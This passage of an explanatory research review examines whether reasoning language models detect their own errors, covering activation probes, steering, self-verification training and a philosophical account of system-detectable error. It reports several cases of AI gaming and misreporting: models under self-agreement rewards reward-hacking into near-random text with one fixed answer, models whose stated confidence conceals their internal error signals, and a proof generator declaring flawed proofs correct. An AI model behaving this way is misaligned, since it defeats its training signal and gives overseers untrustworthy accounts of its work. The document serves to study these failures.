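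The team used the probe to decide when to stop. When the 8-billion-parameter model stopped as soon as the probe rated an answer at least 90% likely to be right, it used 19% fewer tokens and kept its full accuracy of 88.6%. At a threshold of 85%, it used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell to 88.2%. Without the probe, the model kept reasoning after the signal was strong, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most later reflection confirms the answer the model has already reached.

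Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model does not fully use the information. That is true for deciding when to stop, but the model could still use it in other ways, such as to keep a correct answer when rechecking it. The model had also learned from R1's full traces, which often continue after the answer, so it may have had little reason to connect high confidence with stopping.

### Does the probe read the problem or the attempt?

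A probe can score well without detecting any errors in a particular attempt, by predicting that answers to hard problems are probably wrong. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the activations of R1-type models distinguish levels of difficulty, although less clearly in deeper layers, so a probe could use this information.

A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.90 without distinguishing right from wrong attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy problem and one of ten right on a hard problem. The probe gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score. There are 100 ways to pair a right attempt with a wrong one. In 81 pairs, the right attempt is at the easy problem and the wrong one is at the hard problem, so the probe ranks them correctly. It ties on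 the 18 pairs from the same problem and ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18 and the within-problem AUROC is 0.5. If researchers collect only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the score can't show that the probe detects anything about the attempt beyond what the problem alone predicts.

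A measure of problem difficulty that ignored the trace predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens. It scored 0.849 when all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, when attempts were compared only within the same problem. A later search for within-problem information found only a small effect, concentrated in three problems.

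Bulut notes that the result may differ once a model has reached an intermediate answer, which is where Zhang and colleagues placed their probe. But their probe's scores pool answers to all problems, so problem difficulty could explain part of the scores. Difficulty could also explain part of the token savings, because a probe that detects only difficulty would still stop the model early on easy problems.

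In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report that their probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary model, with one trace per problem. To compare attempts at the same problem, they then generated five traces for each of 50 problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong ones. In three of the four ordinary models they list, wrong traces received clearly higher error scores, by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations. In the fourth, the difference was only 0.13. In a distilled R1 model, wrong traces scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant and only 14 problems had mixed results.

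The probe was also little help in choosing between attempts. When Qwen2.5-3B made 12 attempts per problem, the one with the lowest error score was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 was right on 88% of problems. If the probe's 0.95 reflected how well it detected errors in individual attempts, its choices should have been right much closer to 88% of the time.

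A probe might also only be recovering the model's confidence, since models tend to give lower probabilities to the tokens they write when an answer is going wrong. In Yuan and colleagues' test, however, token probabilities alone had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.95 for the probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controlled for difficulty, confidence and answer length. With these controls, activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

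*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) keeps the problem the same and changes only whether the reasoning contains an error, which rules out problem difficulty as the explanation for a probe's results. However, the probe may still be reacting to the planted error as unlikely text, which may be easier to detect than a mistake the model makes itself.

On this evidence, activations contain some information about individual attempts, but much less than the headline scores suggest. Some of that information is a forecast. Yuan and colleagues' probe predicted the outcome from the first reasoning step with an AUROC of 0.79, and a signal at that step can't register a mistake made later.

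### Locating the mistake

A probe that detects a mistake should respond at the step where the mistake occurs. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had each model continue repeatedly from many points in its wrong traces and recorded how often it reached the right answer. In some traces, the model could recover until a particular step, such as one with a sign error, after which its success rate stayed at or below 10%. Other wrong traces remained recoverable at every point tested.

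A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model wrote about verifying or backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77. When the team adjusted the probe's scores for properties such as length, answer form and difficulty, its AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

When a single step had ruined a trace, the probe on the 8-billion-parameter model still rated the trace as more likely right than wrong 81% of the time. It did the same for 47% of wrong traces that had remained recoverable throughout. The probe therefore missed most of the cases in which a self-check at that step would have mattered most.

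The team also trained a probe to locate the step that ruined the trace. On the smaller model, it came within two steps 46.3% of the time, while a rule that used only the length of the trace did so 46.9% of the time. The probe didn't beat this rule in any of ten runs, although an average of five probes did slightly better in one of two training set-ups. The activations may still contain the information, because the labels came from few continuations and, for about half the traces, the stored activations for the final step came from an earlier step.

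Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same activations, using the success rates of the continuations as labels. The first probe tended to score traces that a single step had ruined higher than traces that had stayed recoverable, while the second tended to do the opposite. The two probes' training also differed in other ways, but since the ranking depends on the probe's design, it can't be taken simply as the model's own assessment.

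### Putting the signal to use

Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal they had found to improve answers. Steering the model away from the direction their probe associated with errors raised accuracy by at most 4 points and lowered it by 6 in one setting. They also blended activations from a correct trace into a new attempt. With an equal blend, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can help detect errors but not correct them.

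The experiments support the narrower conclusion that even knowing exactly which answers were wrong would hardly have helped these models, because they couldn't repair them. When the team used the reference answers to request revisions only of wrong answers, accuracy rose by just 1 point. The intervention that reduced accuracy to zero probably disrupted the whole computation, so it is weak evidence about any one signal within it. None of the tests shows whether the signal affects other behaviour, such as when a model decides to recheck a step.

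*What Am I Missing?* (2026) found a similar gap between detecting errors and recovering from them when a reasoning model was interrupted with questions. The model's activations partly indicated whether it was right, but the questions didn't consistently lead it to the right answer. Interrupting the model when it was uncertain also tended to make it doubt correct reasoning.

### A check that compares a result with the target

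The clearest evidence that a model uses an internal signal comes from Countdown, a much simpler task. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on it with R1-Zero's recipe. Training made the model's traces very uniform. Given 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it tried one combination after another and labelled each, writing "(not 28)" after a failure and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20. The team could therefore examine the activations just before each verdict.

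A linear probe predicted whether the model's next verdict would be "this works" or "not", usually with over 90% accuracy after the first few layers. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could also make the model declare success when it had failed, or failure when it had succeeded.

The team searched the feed-forward units for patterns that pointed in the same direction as the probe. The patterns that promoted a "valid" verdict raised the probability of words such as "yes" and "correctly", while those that promoted an "invalid" verdict did the same for words such as "failed" and "not enough", often in Chinese. When the team set only the "valid" patterns to zero, the model became less certain, but "this" remained its most probable next word, so some other component was also contributing to the verdict.

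The researchers expected attention heads to be involved because the model could check an attempt by looking back at the target number in the prompt. Of the 576 heads, they found 33 that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model had reached a correct result. Most of these heads were in the first half of the network, while the units that promoted verdicts were mostly in the second half.

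To test these heads, Lee and colleagues took 300 cases in which the model had found and accepted a correct solution, and disabled the heads whenever it was about to give a verdict. In nearly every case, the model instead labelled the solution a failure and kept trying other combinations. The team then ranked the heads by how strongly their weights would activate the "valid" units. Disabling just three heads, all in the same layer, had almost the same effect and sharply reduced the activity of most of the "valid" units.

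The verdict was readable from the activations and appeared in the model's trace, and intervening on the components behind it changed the model's behavior. But intervening on other small sets of heads could also disable the check, so the three heads are only one important part of a larger mechanism.

The solution was correct in all 300 cases, so the experiment shows that the heads help the model recognise a match, but not that they detect errors. Without them, the model treated correct results as failures, which suggests that it defaults to "not" when it detects no match.

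The target was also in the prompt, so the model only had to compare its result with it. When a model computes 17 × 24, the prompt doesn't contain 408, so such heads have no target to attend to. Lee and colleagues draw the same distinction and only speculate that checks based on a model's general knowledge use similar mechanisms.

Two other models had related components. In Qwen2.5-3B before reinforcement learning, disabling the 33 heads also prevented acceptance in nearly every case, though the model sometimes recovered afterwards. Disabling only the three heads had less effect. RL may therefore have strengthened and concentrated a check that the base model already had. In a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters, disabling several hundred heads usually made the model reject the correct solution at first. It then corrected itself, for example by writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so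 that works," so it evidently had another way to recognize a correct solution.

### Errors that the trace does not mention

Models can be poor at reporting the information in their activations. When Yuan and colleagues asked for a confidence rating out of 5, the model gave wrong traces an average of 4.55 and right ones 4.87. A classifier that used the words of the first reasoning step had an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.79 for the probe on the same step. Yuan and colleagues describe this as concealment, but the model computes its activations from the question and the text, so the information must be present in these in some form. The classifier only weighed which words appeared, and a reader who followed the mathematics might have noticed more.

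A model may also recover from an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started a model's reasoning with text that contained an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let it continue. In one example, the reasoning ended with $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On GSM8K problems, distilled R1 models reasoned to a wrong answer but then gave the right one in 55 to 78% of cases, and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases and recovered without openly correcting it in 20.1%.

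Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. They found the same pattern when they hid the question from the model and when they used newly written problems. The result on new problems counts against memorised answers as the explanation. However, R1-type models often write out a new worked solution after their reasoning, as in an example from Yang and colleagues. Some recoveries may therefore come from redoing the calculation in the final answer, without the model registering the earlier mistake.

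Such recoveries are much rarer when the mistake is the model's own. Without planted errors, they occurred in at most 1.9% of all traces, but most traces had no wrong conclusion to recover from. Among the GSM8K traces that did have one, the four models recovered in about 5 to 11%. A planted slip is probably easier to overcome because the model can usually solve the problem anyway, while a wrong conclusion of its own often means that it can't.

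### Raising and lowering reflection

Steering a model's activations can change how much it reflects. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations just before "wait" with activations at the same kind of token, such as a full stop, where no reflection followed. The two groups were clearly separate in both a small distilled R1 model and its base model. The base model reflected in 0.6% of its own responses to MATH-500, but in 18.6% when given the distilled model's reasoning up to the point of a "wait".

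Zhu and colleagues computed a steering direction from the difference between the model's average activations when "wait" followed a step and when it didn't. Adding this direction raised accuracy by up to 12% on their benchmarks, and subtracting it shortened outputs by over 32% without a significant loss of accuracy. The direction therefore affects whether the model reflects. These results don't show that the direction is an error signal, because the team didn't group the activations by whether the preceding step was wrong.

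Phan and colleagues' steering direction is more closely connected with errors. They subtracted average activations during ordinary correct answers from those during hidden recoveries, and called the result a critique vector. It promotes words such as "Wait" and "Nope". Adding it helped models find about 5 percentage points more of the faulty steps in a benchmark of worked solutions to Olympiad-level math problems, and subtracting it made them find fewer. After planted errors in GSM8K problems, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

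These changes show that the direction affects error detection, but part of the effect may be a greater readiness to report errors, since Qwen3-4B also became somewhat more likely to find fault with correct solutions. In the terms of the injected-error test, steering may lower the criterion c as well as raise the sensitivity d′, and Phan and colleagues don't report the two separately.

On ordinary benchmarks without planted errors, the gains were small and somewhat inconsistent. On AIME 2024 and 2025, no model solved more than two additional problems out of 30, and the 14-billion-parameter R1 model lost a point on GSM8K. Phan and colleagues suggest that a vector derived from simple arithmetic slips helps little when a model lacks the knowledge to solve the problem. They also added the vector at every step, even when there was no error, which can lead a model to revise correct work.

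## Internalization: training the model to be its own verifier

Ordinary RLVR trains checking only indirectly, to the extent that it improves the final answers. Developers can also reward the checking itself, or use the model's own judgement as the reward. Both approaches internalize the verifier by moving some of its work into the model, but methods differ in how much outside judgement remains. In some, a program still marks every answer and every self-check. In others, human experts train a checker that later does most of the marking. Others use no outside judgement and reward the model for agreeing with itself.

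A model often can't fix a wrong solution when told only that it is wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning and found that it still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. They then gave the model its failed solutions and asked it to try again. When told only that the solution was incorrect, it solved 7% of these questions, and adding the right answer to the prompt made no difference. With a step-by-step critique written by a language model, it solved 55%. Such a critique can reveal the correction as well as the error, so the 55% doesn't show how much finding the error helps by itself. But it suggests that a model that has learned only to predict "right" or "wrong" will still lack much of what it needs to fix its mistakes.

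### RISE: rewarding the verdict as well as the answer

Two earlier methods used reinforcement learning to train self-correction. SCoRe (2024) trained models to revise their own answers, and S2R (2025) trained them both to verify and to correct. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, reward the model's verdict on its own work directly. Their method, RISE, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem in a batch. The verifier gives each solution 1 if the final answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong and −1 if it is not in the required box.
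2. A program puts some of these solutions into a new prompt, which states the scoring rules and asks the model to criticise the solution and predict its score.
3. The verifier compares the prediction with the score the solution actually received, and rewards the prediction on the same scale.
4. A single update trains the model on both the solutions and the verdicts.

Suppose the model's boxed answer to 17 × 24 is 398. This is wrong, so the solution earns −0.5. If the model then predicts that its solution will score −0.5, the prediction earns 1, the same as a correct solution. If it predicts 1, the prediction earns −0.5. The verifier checks the predicted score but not the critique before it, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a prediction based on careful checking.

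The team trained three Qwen2.5 base models on 8,523 competition problems and compared them with zero-RL models trained the same way without the verdicts. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. The last column is an upper limit on what a RISE model would score if it called all its solutions wrong, because it assumes that every wrong solution had a boxed answer.

| Model size | Problems solved, zero-RL → RISE | Own solutions judged correctly, zero-RL → RISE | Always predicting "wrong" |
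|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0 → 24.4 | 26.8 → 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3 billion | 32.5 → 33.5 | 35.8 → 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7 billion | 41.7 → 42.9 | 46.6 → 69.2 | 57.1 |

The zero-RL models' verification accuracy was only slightly higher than their problem-solving accuracy, as expected if they approved almost everything. The RISE models rejected their own solutions far more often, and part of their improvement in verification accuracy comes from that alone. The smallest RISE model was no more accurate on average than it could have been by judging every solution wrong. On AIME 2024, where nearly all the solutions were wrong, all three RISE models scored below what that strategy could have achieved.

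The results on MATH-500 are better evidence that the models can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly judged 83.8% of its own solutions, compared with 74.8% if it had approved them all. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 81.0% and 64.3%. In the terms of the injected-error test, RISE seems to have moved the criterion c a long way and also raised the sensitivity d′, but overall accuracy doesn't separate the two effects.

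Better judging improved the models' problem-solving by about one point at most. As the share of verdicts in the training increased, the verdicts kept improving, while problem-solving rose, dipped and rose again. The verdicts were somewhat more useful for choosing between attempts. With four attempts per problem, weighting each vote by the model's own score beat a plain majority vote by 1.9 points for the largest model and 0.2 for the middle-sized one.

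RISE also had some effect on unprompted checking. Responses containing words such as "verify" or "recheck" became slightly more common, and they were correct 1.7 to 6.5 points more often than the zero-RL models' responses with such words. One example asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The zero-RL model answers 222 and correctly "verifies" that it is divisible by 2 and by 3, but doesn't check divisibility by 5, which a multiple of 30 also requires. The RISE model answers 2220 and checks that it is divisible by 10 and by 3. This pair was hand-picked, and the RISE model had the right answer before it checked.

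Liu and colleagues also tried training the model to judge solutions from a finished zero-RL model instead of its own. The trained model solved problems about as well, but its verdicts were much less accurate. A model apparently learns to judge its own work best by practising on its current mistakes.

### How good a checker has to be

A poor checker can still help if the model can try again. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, proved this for a simplified kind of reasoning and tested it on transformers with only 1 to 16 million parameters, which multiply numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles without language. The model labels each step as right or wrong after producing it. If the label is "wrong", a program discards the step and the model tries again from the same position. A language model can't discard a step this way within its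 own trace, because the rejected step stays in its context.

Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right. The false-acceptance rate e₊ is the share of wrong steps that pass the check, and the false-rejection rate e₋ is the share of right steps that fail it. Then

share of steps accepted = (1 − μ)e₊ + μ(1 − e₋)

With μ = 0.6, e₊ = 0.2 and e₋ = 0.1, the model proposes 60 right steps and 40 wrong ones in every 100. It accepts 54 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, 62 in all. About 87% of the accepted steps (54/62) are right, compared with 60% without a check.

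In the simplified problem, one wrong accepted step ruins the answer, so the check helps more as solutions get longer. Five steps are all correct 8% of the time without the check (0.6⁵) and 50% of the time with it (0.87⁵).

The check helps if accepted steps are right more often than proposed ones, that is, if

μ(1 − e₋) / [(1 − μ)e₊ + μ(1 − e₋)] > μ

Dividing by μ and rearranging gives 1 − e₋ > e₊, or e₊ + e₋ < 1. The model only has to accept right steps at a higher rate than wrong ones, whatever the value of μ. The table below shows what different checkers do when μ = 0.6.

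| Checker | e₊ | e₋ | Accepted steps that are right | Attempts per accepted step | Five steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 60% | 1 | 8% |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 2 | 8% |
| Lenient | 0.8 | 0.05 | 64% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Good | 0.2 | 0.1 | 87% | 1.6 | 50% |
| Overly strict | 0.05 | 0.9 | 75% | 12.5 | 24% |

The overly strict checker satisfies the theorem's condition but needs 12.5 attempts for every step it accepts, so a model with a limited budget would often run out before finishing. Yu and colleagues therefore consider false rejections worse than false acceptances in practice, although both lower accuracy when the budget is unlimited.

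The terminal agents discussed earlier meet the condition easily. They accepted 38.6% of their wrong solutions and rejected 9.7% of their right ones, for a total of 0.48. But the theorem assumes that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. A model may fail a step because it doesn't know how to do it, and Yu and colleagues show that the condition becomes stricter if each rejection lowers the chance of success. The condition is also harder to meet when the check largely repeats the earlier reasoning, as many of R1's and QwQ's final checks did.

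The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Checking raised accuracy in all but the smallest models, and it helped most when false rejections were rare. Letting the model go back several steps helped on Sudoku, where a wrong board can visibly break the rules, but not on multiplication, where finding an error means redoing the earlier work.

The team first trained the models to check steps by giving them the correct label for each one. It then applied GRPO with a reward only for the final answer. On multiplication, false rejections became rarer, but false acceptances became more common. Accuracy improved on problems like those in training and hardly changed on larger ones. The models probably became more accepting because rejecting a correct step used up one of their limited attempts, and accepting more steps of every kind is an easy change to learn. Outcome rewards can therefore make a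 model less critical of its own work, and the zero-RL models in the RISE experiment were similarly lenient. These rewards don't always have this effect, since OLMo-3's markers became more sensitive to planted errors under a similar reward.

### A checker for proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because no program could grade them reliably. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) uses a trained language model to grade them instead. The method has three parts.

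The first part is a proof verifier, a model trained with reinforcement learning to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. The training data is a sample of machine-written proofs that mathematicians scored as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The reward for the predicted score is 1 minus its distance from the mathematicians' score, so predicting 0.5 for a proof they scored 0 still gets a reward of 0.5.

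This reward has the same weakness as RISE's. A model can give a bad proof the right score while listing errors that aren't in it. The second part, a meta-verifier, therefore checks whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. Mathematicians again supplied the first training examples. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so invented errors lower the reward even if the score is right. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, without making its scores less accurate. However, both averages come from the meta-verifier's own ratings, which the verifier was trained to raise.

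The third part is the generator, which writes the proofs. Shao and colleagues observed that when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof followed by an assessment of its own work, with the reward

R = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (meta-verifier's rating of the assessment)

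The next table shows this reward for several cases, assuming the output has the right format and the meta-verifier gives the assessment full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and a higher reward still for a better proof. It therefore does best when it finds flaws while it can still fix them. Unlike R1-Zero's reward, this reward covers both the whole argument and the self-check.

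The generator and verifier also improve each other. The generator starts as a copy of the verifier, and its new proofs contain subtler errors, which are used to train the next verifier. To label these proofs without experts, the team ran the verifier on each one many times and used the meta-verifier to check every reported problem. Each proof was labelled with the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses had given it, or with 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The team reports that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

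The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition whose top human contestant scored 90. Human experts marked its best proofs. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. On the problems it didn't solve, it usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

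Because humans did the marking, this is the strongest evidence that a language model can learn to check arguments that have no answer key. It doesn't show how much the self-grading contributed, since the results also depend on the search and the base model. If the verifier misses an error in every analysis, the flawed proof is automatically labeled correct and used in the next round of training. Running more analyses with the same model only helps catch errors that it notices some of the time.

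### Rewarding agreement and confidence

Some methods do without outside judgement entirely. The most common one is a vote. The model answers a question many times, a program takes the most frequent answer as the right one, and every output that gives this answer earns a reward of 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe a 2025 method called TTRL as an early example. Another method, Intuitor, rewards the model's confidence. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which introduced it, uses a reward called self-certainty:

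r = average over all positions t of KL(U ‖ π(· | question, tokens before t))

U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities π are from U. The reward is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, regardless of which tokens they are.

Both rewards rely on a model's frequent or confident answers being right more often than its others. Suppose that 9 of 16 outputs for 17 × 24 end in 408 and 7 end in 398. The vote then gives the same rewards as a verifier. If 9 end in 398 and 7 in 408, the vote reverses them. GRPO would then give each 398 an advantage of +0.88 and each 408 one of −1.13, whereas with a verifier it would give them −0.88 and +1.13. Training on the vote would therefore discourage an output in which the model first wrote 398, checked it and changed it to 408.

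The early results were nevertheless good. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a vote over 32 outputs per question. The model's average accuracy on three competition tests peaked at about double the base model's. When the training problems came from MATH or older AIME papers, training on the vote matched training on the real answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* likewise reports that Intuitor matched GRPO on mathematics. Random rewards can also raise scores in the Qwen2.5-Math family, so the gains there are weaker evidence for self-judgement than they look.

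With longer training on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while a model trained on the real answers kept improving. The model's reward from the vote jumped as its accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues found that the collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Training on MATH also collapsed after more than two passes through the problems.

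A collapsed model can still produce correct reasoning before giving a wrong answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions, with rewards set by a vote among the model's outputs. The model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 g of sugar, and it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. In both cases it then gives 0 as its final answer and earns the full reward because all its other outputs also end in 0, so training no longer rewards it for using the correct reasoning in its trace.

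### Why agreement collapses

A model that gives the same answer every time gets a perfect score from a vote, so the collapsed behaviour is one of the best possible solutions to the task the training sets. The intermediate steps are easiest to see with one question and two possible answers. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculated that with a vote over three outputs, the average push towards an answer with probability p is proportional to

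p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At p = 0.6 this is 0.048, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.048. The training therefore strengthens whichever answer is already ahead, whether or not it is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for any number of answers, with the probability of the model's most probable answer approaching 1.

He and colleagues call this sharpening and argue that it applies to confidence rewards as well as votes. Such training helps when the answers the model initially favours are mostly right and hurts when they are not. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method that used the model's own signals, and the timing depended mainly on the model. This counts against the claim in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that computing self-certainty from the current model guards against exploitation of the reward.

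Sharpening explains why a model settles on one answer per question, but not why it ends up giving the same answer to all of them. The number of training questions matters here. According to Ding, He and colleagues found training stable with 128 problems or fewer, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Ding's explanation is that some parameters affect only one question while others affect all of them, for example through a general preference for the answer 0. With N questions, each question's own parameters receive only 1/N of the training signal, but the shared ones receive all of it. More questions therefore slow down the settling of each one and leave more time for a shared preference to take over. In Ding's model, this happens once N exceeds roughly

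N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F*/F(a)])

Here λ is the strength of the shared parameters' effect, and δ is the size of the accidental preference that starts the process. F(a) is the push at the model's initial level of confidence, and F* is the largest possible push. If λ doubles, the critical number falls to about a quarter of its previous value. Models that start out more confident can train on more questions before they collapse.

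Simulations agreed with the formula. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring the direction made the collapse return. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the formula doesn't yet make reliable predictions for networks. Ding's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

### Fixed and moving standards

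One remedy suggests that training becomes unstable because the model can change the labels it is rewarded for matching. Shafayat and colleagues stored the base model's majority answers and trained on these fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that of training on the changing vote. The stored labels included the base model's mistakes, so their accuracy can't explain the difference. But the model could no longer increase its reward by changing the labels, and answering 0 to every problem would have matched few of them.

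Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, even when the team chose them by how strongly the model's outputs agreed with each other. Stopping training at the right moment preserved the peak accuracy, but finding that moment required a small set of problems with known answers, equal to 1% of the training set, so the method still relied on outside judgement.

Training on a small set avoids the collapse for another reason. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the outputs soon agreed on each problem, so all the advantages became zero and the model stopped changing, with its accuracy still high. However, He and colleagues report that training on small sets can be stable even when all the model's initial majority answers are wrong, so a stable run doesn't show that the model's standard is accurate.

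These experiments test agreement and confidence, neither of which requires the model to go back over its work. Sixteen outputs with the same mistake agree perfectly, for example. The results therefore don't show that every learned check decays without a verifier. He et al. also tried rewards based on self-verification, for tasks where testing an answer is easier than finding one, and saw continued improvement without the collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary. DeepSeekMath-V2 is another partial example, since its last two rounds used no human labels and experts still approved most of its proofs. But its checker had first learned from experts, and two rounds are too few to show how long the checker would stay accurate.

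Current evidence suggests that a model's self-checks can keep tracking correctness without an answer key if the problem itself contains something to test answers against. They may also do so for a while if the model was first trained to check using outside judgements. When the reward depends only on the model's current answers or confidence, the checks track correctness only while the model's most likely answers are right, and prolonged training can make the checks unreliable even if those answers were right at first. This risk is limited to training, since the model's parameters don't change in use.

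## System-detectable error: whether the model can find itself wrong

A probe that rates 398 as probably wrong gives that information to the researchers, not to the model. Some philosophers hold that a system can represent anything only if the system itself can find out that it is wrong.

In *Interaction and Representation*, the philosopher Mark Bickhard calls this requirement system-detectable error. A representation is a state that is about something and can therefore be true or false. Bickhard argues that a state can be right for a system only if it can also be wrong for that system, and that it can represent something for the system only if it can be right for it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is wrong for the person who reads it, but the mistake makes no difference to anything the thermometer does. By this argument, its readings are never right for the thermometer either.

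Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, requires only that a system can detect its errors "however fallibly and occasionally", so a model that misses most of its mistakes could still meet the requirement. He argues that error can't guide behaviour or learning unless the system can detect it. Because animals clearly use error to guide both, he rejects any theory of representation that makes such detection impossible.

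### The frog and the pebble

Many theories hold that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs when a cow is near, but also when a horse is near on a dark night. The state then correlates with "cow, or horse on a dark night", and if correlation is all that matters, the animal has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that horses set off the state only because cows do, while cows would set it off even if horses never did. He used this one-way dependence to classify the response to the horse as an error.

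Bickhard's counterexample is a poison that mimics one of the body's signalling molecules. The poison works on a cell only because the real molecule does, which is the same one-way dependence, yet the cell isn't representing anything. And even if Fodor's test worked, the animal couldn't apply it, because that would take an observer who could see the cows, the horses and the brain state.

In other theories, what a state represents depends on its history. For Ruth Millikan, a frog's internal state represents flies if evolution selected such states for tracking flies. Fred Dretske gives a similar role to what the individual has learned. These theories allow for error, since a frog that snaps at a pebble is in a state that is supposed to represent a fly. But the frog knows nothing about its ancestors, so it can't use their history to find the mistake. Even if it could, it would have to compare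 what the state should represent with what is actually in front of it, and it relies on that same state to detect what is in front of it.

The intervention experiments bear more directly on Bickhard's criterion than probe results or training history do, because they test whether a signal changes what the model does. Probe results are correlations between activations and correctness, and R1-Zero's training is a history of selection, so theories based on correlation or selection are both tempting for language models. But a model multiplying 17 by 24 can't check its answer against the researchers' labels or the 10,400 steps of its training.

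### An expected outcome that fails to arrive

Bickhard's own account starts from the problem of choosing what to do. A frog may have two flies and a worm within reach while a hawk's shadow passes overhead. To choose, it needs some indication of which actions are possible and what each would lead to. If these indications already represented the world, the account would explain representation by representation. Bickhard avoids this by making the expected outcome an internal state of the system:

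1. The system can point to internal states that it might enter, as a computer program points to a location in memory, without representing anything.
2. It links types of interaction to the internal states they might produce.
3. It selects an interaction by the outcome linked to it.
4. It carries out the interaction and either enters the expected state or doesn't, depending partly on the environment.
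5. Either result is a fact within the system that can influence what it does next.

The frog's expectation can be true or false because it presupposes conditions that the frog doesn't spell out. For example, flicking out its tongue and eating works only if something edible is in the right place. If the expected state doesn't arrive, at least one presupposition was false, though the frog may not be able to tell which. A frog that swallows a pebble and doesn't enter the state that eating normally produces therefore has evidence of a mistake, and it can use that evidence without knowing anything about its ancestors.

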